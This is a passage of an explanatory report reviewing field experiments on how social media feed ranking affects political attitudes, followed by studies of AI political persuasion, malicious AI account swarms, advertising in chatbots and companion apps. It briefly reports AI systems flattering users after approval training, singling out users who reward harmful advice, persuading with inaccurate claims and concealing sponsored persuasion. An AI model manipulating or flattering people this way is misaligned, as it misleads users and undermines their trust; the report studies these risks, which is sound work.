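AI services that answer questions using material from Wikipedia or the programming site Stack Overflow share part of this structure. Each person saves time by asking a chatbot, but the sites lose visits, potential editors and donors, and new public answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and blamed both generative AI and social media. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. As fewer people post on a site, those who still rely on it get fewer answers and have more reason to switch, so the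 first inequality becomes easier to satisfy. The second is doubtful, because many users might prefer having chatbots and a weaker Stack Overflow to having the old site without chatbots. If so, the AI services are extracting from a shared resource, but their users are not in a collective trap.

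## Field experiments on political attitudes and hostility

In the TikTok and Instagram experiments, researchers asked students to value whole platforms. Other teams have tested whether how a feed ranks posts affects people's politics. They changed the feeds of randomly chosen users, then compared those users' political views with those of people whose feeds stayed the same.

Most of these experiments measured *affective polarization*, which is dislike of the opposing political party's supporters. Participants rate how warmly they feel towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives her own party 80 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. In the United States, the average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). A change of one or two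 degrees is tiny for one person but equals roughly two to three years of the national trend.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In the best-known experiment, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). One hypothesis was that the chronological feed would make people less polarized on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

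People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the feed did not detectably change their hostility to the other party, their views on issues or their knowledge of politics. Facebook users with the chronological feed liked fewer political posts, but were no more or less likely to sign petitions or attend rallies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

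The trial was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarization, so the result rules out a large effect on the people whose feeds changed, but not a very small one.

Other experiments from the same collaboration also found little effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a trial with 23,377 users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Participants saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side, but none of eight attitude measures changed. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), researchers cut about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously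 seen a lot of such content.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While Guess and colleagues were running their trial, Meta was changing the feed that their control group saw. It made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, when the trial had tested an unusually cautious version of it.

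Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta data and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. They think the emergency measures probably caused this drop, and that the drop could explain much of the difference between the two feeds.

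A rough calculation suggests the emergency measures would not explain the whole difference between the feeds. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the measures had removed 24% of such posts from the ranked feed, it would have contained about 78 without them, still fewer than 100. But the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and the drop began only on 3 November, nearly halfway through the trial, so the figures can't be combined exactly.

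Nobody outside Meta and a congressional committee has seen a full list of the measures. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), a former committee investigator describes a leaked memo he helped write, which covers 12 of the 63. Some measures reduced a post's reach in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. A post rated 60% likely to do so would lose 60% of its reach. Others demoted low-quality news publishers, or posts containing phrases linked to claims of voter fraud. Facebook withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measures in early December, so the control group's feed changed more than once during the trial. According to Jackson, the researchers behind the trial stand by their results and say they had warned against reading too much into them.

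The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it also affects the finding on attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary ranking is more inflammatory than the version people had in late 2020, a chronological feed might change attitudes more in an ordinary year. The result from Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues makes this less likely as far as untrustworthy sources are concerned, because even a 70% cut did not change attitudes. However, their trial took place during the same election and did not test removing hate speech and incitement, which the emergency measures also reduced.

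### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off, whereas Guess and colleagues only switched it off. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid each one to use a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

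Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one in each group, in which some people switched to the other feed and the rest kept the one they had.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political views 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. For instance, people who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (about 25% compared with 20%) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. Their engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

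Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on political views. The index moved an estimated 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, which is not significantly different from zero. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the index should have moved 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. More than three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment, so its estimate is more precise, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two effects.

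Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people said they supported. The ranked feed seems to have changed people's views on that summer's news without making them dislike the other party more.

The researchers also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Posts from political activists made up 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common.

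In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the ranking promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which happened to be more conservative where and when the experiment ran. If so, the same software could push people leftwards in another country. The experiment can't show whether this or a deliberate design to favour conservatives explains the result, because both would produce the same feed. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

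### Newly followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts that each post once a day. The ranked feed shows her posts from strangers, and she starts following five activists who each post ten times a day. If she goes back to the chronological feed, she will still follow the activists, and they will supply 50 of the 100 posts in it each day.

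Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already have made many such choices, unlike someone who has always used the chronological feed. Switching the ranked feed off may therefore change less than it seems to.

Lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, and no more likely to follow liberal ones. People who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed. The researchers also checked what participants would see in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. It contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts for those who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout, although few participants supplied these data.

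New follows probably don't explain the whole shift in opinion. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, or about ten people in a group of 280. If these people alone produced the average shift of 0.12 SD, they would have had to move by more than 3 SD each, which is implausible. The measure misses people who already followed one conservative account and added more, but many participants probably still changed their views a little because of posts they saw in the ranked feed, whether or not they followed the writers.

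Another, simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that people had to choose the chronological feed, because the ranked one was the default, so they may differ from other users in ways that make them react more strongly. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and other measured characteristics did not explain the difference, but they can't rule out personality. They could test their explanation by switching the algorithm on for chronological users, then off after seven weeks, and checking whether the new opinions last.

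### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased political content, so a benefit from less incivility could have cancelled a harm from more political content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts, using a browser extension to move them up or down in X's ranked feed. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, is a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025.

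A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

The study took place in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. It consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In both, participants used their normal feed for three days and an altered one for seven.

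| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Each confidence interval nearly reaches zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. But the experiments used different participants and produced opposite effects, as the researchers had predicted, which makes a fluke much less likely. About three-quarters of participants said they didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, so few participants can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

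Oddly, increasing the number of hostile posts by 23% had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the increase should have cooled feelings by only about half a degree, which the wide confidence intervals allow for. Alternatively, the added posts may have been unusually powerful because the researchers chose ones that matched the participant's own politics.

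The changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but were gone by the final survey. The difference in warmth was still there the day after the experiment, but the researchers did not test how long it lasted. They also found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts. The study was too small to rule out modest losses, so it doesn't prove that a company could remove hostile posts without losing engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' longer experiment did find a loss of engagement on Facebook.

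The experiment shows that hostile political posts can affect how people feel about the other party. It doesn't measure how much of that hostility X's ranking adds, because both groups started from the ranked feed, but Milli and colleagues' audit suggests the ranking adds some.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether alternative rankings would work over a longer period and on more than one platform. Its organisers held a competition for ideas, chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues analysed 9,386 American desktop users. Each user had one of the five rankings or, in the control group, the platforms' own.

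- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that broke with party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, a form of bridging-based ranking.
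- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views, up to 15% of the feed.

On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it widens nationally in two and a half years. It shrank partly because participants felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

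All five rankings moved the index in the same direction, but only "Add News" (0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD) had statistically significant effects individually. The experiment was too small to show that these two were better than the rest.

People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The organisers say in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why the effect varied by platform. The title is fair for X, but most of the rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit. Diverse Approval was the exception, as it reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit.

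Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, measured by an index of whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The index fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both replaced some posts from accounts people followed with posts from accounts they didn't, and news can be depressing. One of the two rankings that most clearly reduced polarization also worsened people's experiences. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on the index.

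The rankings did not significantly affect well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. They did not improve knowledge of the news either, although Add News was designed to. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### How solid is the fall in polarization?

The fall in polarization only just passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would still have a 40% chance of passing. The researchers did name the outcomes in advance, and the five rankings produced similar results, which is encouraging. But all five were compared with the same control group, so an odd result in that group would affect every comparison.

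Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 45% removed it within a week or otherwise didn't qualify for the analysis, and only 3,739 completed the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankings, a difference that would have biased the comparison. But those who stayed may be unusually patient or interested in politics.

However, the experiment probably understates how much each ranking would affect someone who always saw it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. If a participant did 40% of her scrolling on a desktop and the effect was proportional to exposure, applying the ranking to all her scrolling would have two and a half times the effect, or about 0.07 SD.

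The organisers have an interest in the result. Google's Jigsaw unit helped to fund the two rankings that used its software, one of which was among the two most successful. Several team members are now building similar feeds for the social network Bluesky. The organisers still published the drop in user experience and the many null results.

### What a trial of a few feeds can miss

In all these experiments, a few thousand people got a different feed while millions of others kept the old one. This is a problem if the feed affects people indirectly, through what other people post and come to regard as normal. When treating one participant also changes the outcomes of others, researchers call this *interference*.

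Suppose people's average hostility would be 20 points without engagement-based ranking. Ranking adds 1 point directly to anyone who has a ranked feed, because of the posts it selects. It adds another 4 points to everybody once most people have ranked feeds, because writers learn to post angrier things and readers come to see anger as normal. A user's hostility then depends on her own feed and on everyone else's:

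| | Her feed is ranked | Her feed is chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else's is ranked | 25 | 24 |
| Everyone else's is chronological | 21 | 20 |

A trial that gives a few people chronological feeds compares their hostility score of 24 with the control group's 25 and measures an effect of 1 point. Changing every feed would lower hostility by 5 points, from 25 to 20. The trial correctly measures the effect on its participants but misses four-fifths of the effect of ranking.

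A larger trial doesn't solve the problem. If a tenth of all users got chronological feeds, the indirect effect might shrink from 4 points to 3.6. Both groups would become 0.4 points less hostile, and the difference between them would still be 1 point.

Changing the feeds of whole communities would capture more of the indirect effect. If people in one city got chronological feeds and 60% of the posts they saw came from other people in that city, a comparison with other cities would pick up the direct effect of 1 point plus 60% of the indirect effect of 4 points, or 3.4 points in total. None of the four experiments did this. Meta's emergency measures changed the feed for everyone, but they coincided with a disputed election, so a simple before-and-after comparison of attitudes would not isolate their effect.

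The 4 points are made up to show what trials can miss. The real indirect effect could be zero or go in the opposite direction. For example, if the angriest users posted more to win back lost attention, changing every feed would reduce hostility by less than the trial predicted.

Some evidence suggests that changing what people see may also affect others indirectly, by changing what people post. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that participants who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves, but nobody measured whether their followers then became less hostile. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide ranking change to have larger effects than their trial, because users would post differently and journalists and politicians would adapt to what the new ranking rewarded. Their trial couldn't test either prediction. Milli and colleagues likewise note that the trial by Guess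 and colleagues did not cover the possibility that ranking changes what people produce.

Interference can also reach people who never use the platform. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions to the X study, the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that journalists and politicians use X heavily, so a small shift there could affect newspapers and parliamentary debates. A survey of X users would not measure these wider effects either.

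### Fitting the four results together

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time before final survey | Main political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, Facebook and Instagram | Up to 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked, X | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, X | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
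| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts, X | 1 week | Feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, Facebook, X and Reddit | About 3 to 4 months | Affective polarization 0.027 SD lower |

These results conflict less than headlines might suggest. Neither of the two experiments that switched off an existing algorithm detected a change in attitudes. No one found that replacing a chronological feed with a ranked one increases affective polarization. Affective polarization fell only when researchers selected posts for their tone or content.

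That makes sense if the kind of content matters more than whether software ranks it. A chronological feed doesn't promote posts that provoke reactions, but it still shows every angry post by the accounts a person follows. Showing people more posts from the other side, which is a different treatment from removing insults, may not help either. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites a Twitter experiment in which people became more polarized after seeing posts by opinion leaders from the opposing party.

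The Facebook trial by Guess and colleagues could reliably detect changes in affective polarization as small as about 0.032 SD. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge estimated a fall of 0.027 SD, which the Facebook trial could easily have missed. The true effects in the two studies could therefore be nearly the same, even though one found no detectable effect and the other found a significant reduction.

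Platforms also differ in how much political content people see. About half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues studied were political, while political information and news were only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook in 2020. Changing how a platform ranks political posts will have less effect on people who see few of them.

Finally, the experiments measured different outcomes. An opinion about a current criminal investigation may be easier to shift in seven weeks than a feeling about a party that someone has disliked for twenty years. Guess and colleagues found no change in views on issues, but they only switched the algorithm off. Nobody has repeated the part of the X experiment that switched it on using Facebook, where almost everyone already uses the ranked feed.

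Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. One in 2018 reduced an index of political polarization, though not its measures of affective polarization. Another in 2020 reduced reported support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results hint that the accounts people already follow matter, but leaving a platform changes too much else for the experiments to show this conclusively.

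### Do users or algorithms decide what people see?

Some researchers think studies of algorithmic effects are misdirected, because people mostly see what they have chosen to see. Data from X strongly support this view on the partisan mix of political posts. In the chronological feed, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts that Democrats saw and 52.4% of those that Republicans and independents saw. In the ranked feed, the shares were 9.3% and 54.2%. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 47 percentage points in the chronological feed and 45 in the ranked feed. Whom people followed mattered far more than the ranking, which slightly narrowed the gap.

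The pattern looks similar on Facebook, where most of what people saw in 2020 came from like-minded sources, though not because of ranking. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on the Meta studies, points out that in the trial by Guess and colleagues, people with the ranked feed saw less political content from like-minded sources than people with the chronological one. This does not fit well with the popular idea that algorithms confine people to those who agree with them.

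Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that a small share of users saw most of the untrustworthy content. This is weaker evidence of user demand than it seems. Those users may have sought the content out, but a ranking that responds to clicks would also concentrate it among the people who click on it, and both could be true of the same person.

The demand view also assumes that people choose for themselves which accounts to follow, but the X experiment shows that this is only partly true. Participants who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than they otherwise would have. Comparisons between ranked and chronological feeds, such as Milli and colleagues' audit, miss this effect. To measure it, a platform could give randomly chosen new users a chronological feed from their first day and, a year later, compare the accounts they follow with those followed by other new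 users.

User demand probably explains most of the difference in whose politics people see. It explains less about tone, because someone can follow a politician for her views on taxes and still get mainly her attacks on opponents if those draw the most replies. The Facebook trial is consistent with this, since people saw more political content but less uncivil content without the ranking.

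## What more capable AI could add

The feeds in these experiments mostly ranked posts that people had written. A large language model can also write the posts and talk to anyone who replies. Until recently, four things limited how far anyone could exploit shared attention, norms and trust. Persuasive material took time and money to produce, senders knew little about individual readers, software planned only a short way ahead, and running many convincing accounts took many people. AI has removed most of the first limit. There is less evidence that it has removed the other three, and better knowledge of individuals has so far added surprisingly little to persuasion.

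### The price of a conversation

Campaigns have long been able to print one argument a million times, but each conversation needed a person to conduct it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared participants who read a 200-word message written by a model with participants who discussed the issue with it. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5.

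The full study covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, talked to a model told to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. On average across conditions, opinion moved by 9.4 points relative to a control group.

Models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than either approach.

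A model's size mattered less than its training. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, but two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5. They also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the participant's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need the largest models or the cooperation of the companies that make them.

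The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors may simply result from producing so many claims.

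### AI against expert persuaders

These results don't show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with an AI or a human, without being told which.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion |
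|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | | About 13 points |

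The debaters had picked the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. They included four world champions.

The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the number of claims explains much of the AI's lead, although participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood.

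Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages, far more than an AI conversation costs. However, all the conversations were in text between strangers, and a canvasser may do better in person.

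By making detailed arguments easy to produce, AI could also wear down a signal that people rely on. Someone who could cite dozens of relevant facts had usually studied the subject, so a detailed case was some evidence of knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, though their data can't confirm it. If people do, they will eventually learn to discount detailed arguments, including those of honest experts.

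*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) describes a similar problem in public consultations. Officials may take a fluent, well-organised comment as a sign that its sender knows and cares about the issue. Once everyone can get help from AI, fluency no longer indicates either, even if a real person sent every comment.

### Knowing the individual

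Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, although many people worry that AI will find the argument that works on each person. The study gave models information about participants, including their starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine demographic and political details. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation increased it by more than 1 point.

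This is good evidence that tailoring political arguments to a short profile does little. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year, because no model in the study had that much information. Knowledge of individuals may also be more useful for choosing a target than for choosing an argument. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, a model trained on approval learned to pick out the 2% of simulated users who would reward harmful advice.

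### Lasting effects and long campaigns

If people's opinions soon drift back, a persuader has to keep persuading them. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but they checked that uneven dropout could not explain the result on attitudes.

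Repeated conversations might maintain a larger effect than a single one. Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points and 40% of her total shift survives until the next month. With monthly conversations, her shift would eventually reach about 17 points after each one and fall to about 7 before the next. Later arguments probably add less than this assumes, and few people would volunteer for a monthly talk about the same policy. The 2026 paper lists repeated conversations as a question for future research.

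There is even less evidence about planning. The simulated recommenders described earlier learned to shift users' tastes for later reward, but the persuasion trials tested models in a single sitting, so they can't show whether an AI given six months to win someone over would use the time well.

### Fabricated consensus

One operator with many accounts can also influence people by appearing to be a crowd. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. They worry most about "synthetic consensus", in which apparently independent voices from different communities seem to agree. A false majority could persuade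 people without evidence.

The danger comes from one person posing as many independent people. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true and thinks any one stranger has a 60% chance of being right about it. If ten strangers independently tell her it is true, she can be 98% sure. But if the ten are accounts controlled by one person, she has heard only one opinion and should be only 60% sure.

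Suppose the ten are independent, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that a single operator controls them. Ten independent people rarely all agree, but an operator can always make ten accounts agree, so their unanimity makes her suspicious. Her confidence should fall from 98% to about 74%. Even when fake crowds are rare, they therefore take away much of what people learn from real ones.

Parts of this threat already exist. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe robocalls in January 2024 that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters to "save their vote" for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 people. Schroeder and colleagues list deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The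 copies are probably aimed at the software that collects training data for language models. The network is evidence of its operators' aims, but it doesn't show how far they have changed any model's answers.

More recently, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. None of these examples, as described, combines all the features of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as "a plausible near-future escalation" and calls for researchers to define observable signs of them.

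The forecast is that AI will combine these parts effectively. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test messages continuously and to stay in communities long enough to shift their norms, but they say the harms to democracy are conditional. Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter is a reason for caution about the forecast. People ran it by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of this to the limits of human labour, which AI would ease. But producing posts with less labour would not by itself have reached the other 99% of users.

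Platforms have mixed incentives to stop fake crowds. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, but users may leave if they can't find other humans. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep the problem at a tolerable level instead of eliminating it.

### Assistants that carry advertising

A swarm has to find an audience, whereas people bring their questions to an assistant. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on it. By the end of August, less than 200 days after the ads launched, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026), or roughly a dollar per weekly user.

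ChatGPT's adverts appear only on its free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. OpenAI says it labels the adverts and that they don't influence answers (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation*, 2026). Google shows adverts above, below and, in some markets, within its AI search summaries, while Anthropic says its assistant Claude will carry no adverts and no product placements that users haven't asked for (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026).

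An experiment shows why it matters whether adverts stay out of the answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book using a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and afterwards asked participants which books the tool had favoured. The last column shows the average share of correct guesses, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

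| How the tool promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

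Putting sponsored books first made little difference to how many people chose one, but persuasion nearly tripled the share who did. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. All five models tested produced similar results.

The harm to each reader was probably small. Participants were about as willing to give up their book for $1 whichever tool they had used, and when the researchers revealed the sponsored books, only about 5 percentage points more of those who had faced persuasion took the money. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no worse than the rest. Real sponsors might pay most to promote products that would otherwise sell badly.

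Salvi and colleagues built this shopping tool and told it to persuade, so the experiment is not evidence that any commercial assistant biases its answers. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its adverts are more like the placement conditions, which had little effect. But Reuters reported that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents in September, and if such an agent argues for its sponsor's products, a label alone may not protect users much.

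Adverts can also influence how an assistant behaves without any advertiser changing its answers. Longer and more frequent conversations create more chances to show adverts, so a company that sells them has a reason to train its assistant to keep people talking. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released before it sold adverts, showed that training on users' approval can produce flattery by accident. A company that sells subscriptions also wants people to come back, but it earns nothing extra when a conversation goes on too long.

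The incentive is strongest for AI companions, if their operators earn more when users spend more time with them. A companion can hold a lonely man's attention by being good company, or by making him less inclined to see his friends. In the second case his friends would lose out too, like Julia in the story of the email helper. *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay from the research group Forethought, suggests that long relationships with companions could give their operators more persuasive influence than people can achieve at scale. This is plausible, but neither the short persuasion trials nor the book experiment tested it.

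An experiment cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) found that labelling an advert for something the user had asked about made the AI seem less neutral and lowered trust in it. As with fake reviews, users could also become suspicious of honest operators' assistants.

### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't require AI to deceive anyone. It starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting. But these institutions also need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideologies need living followers, so an institution that neglects people too badly weakens itself.

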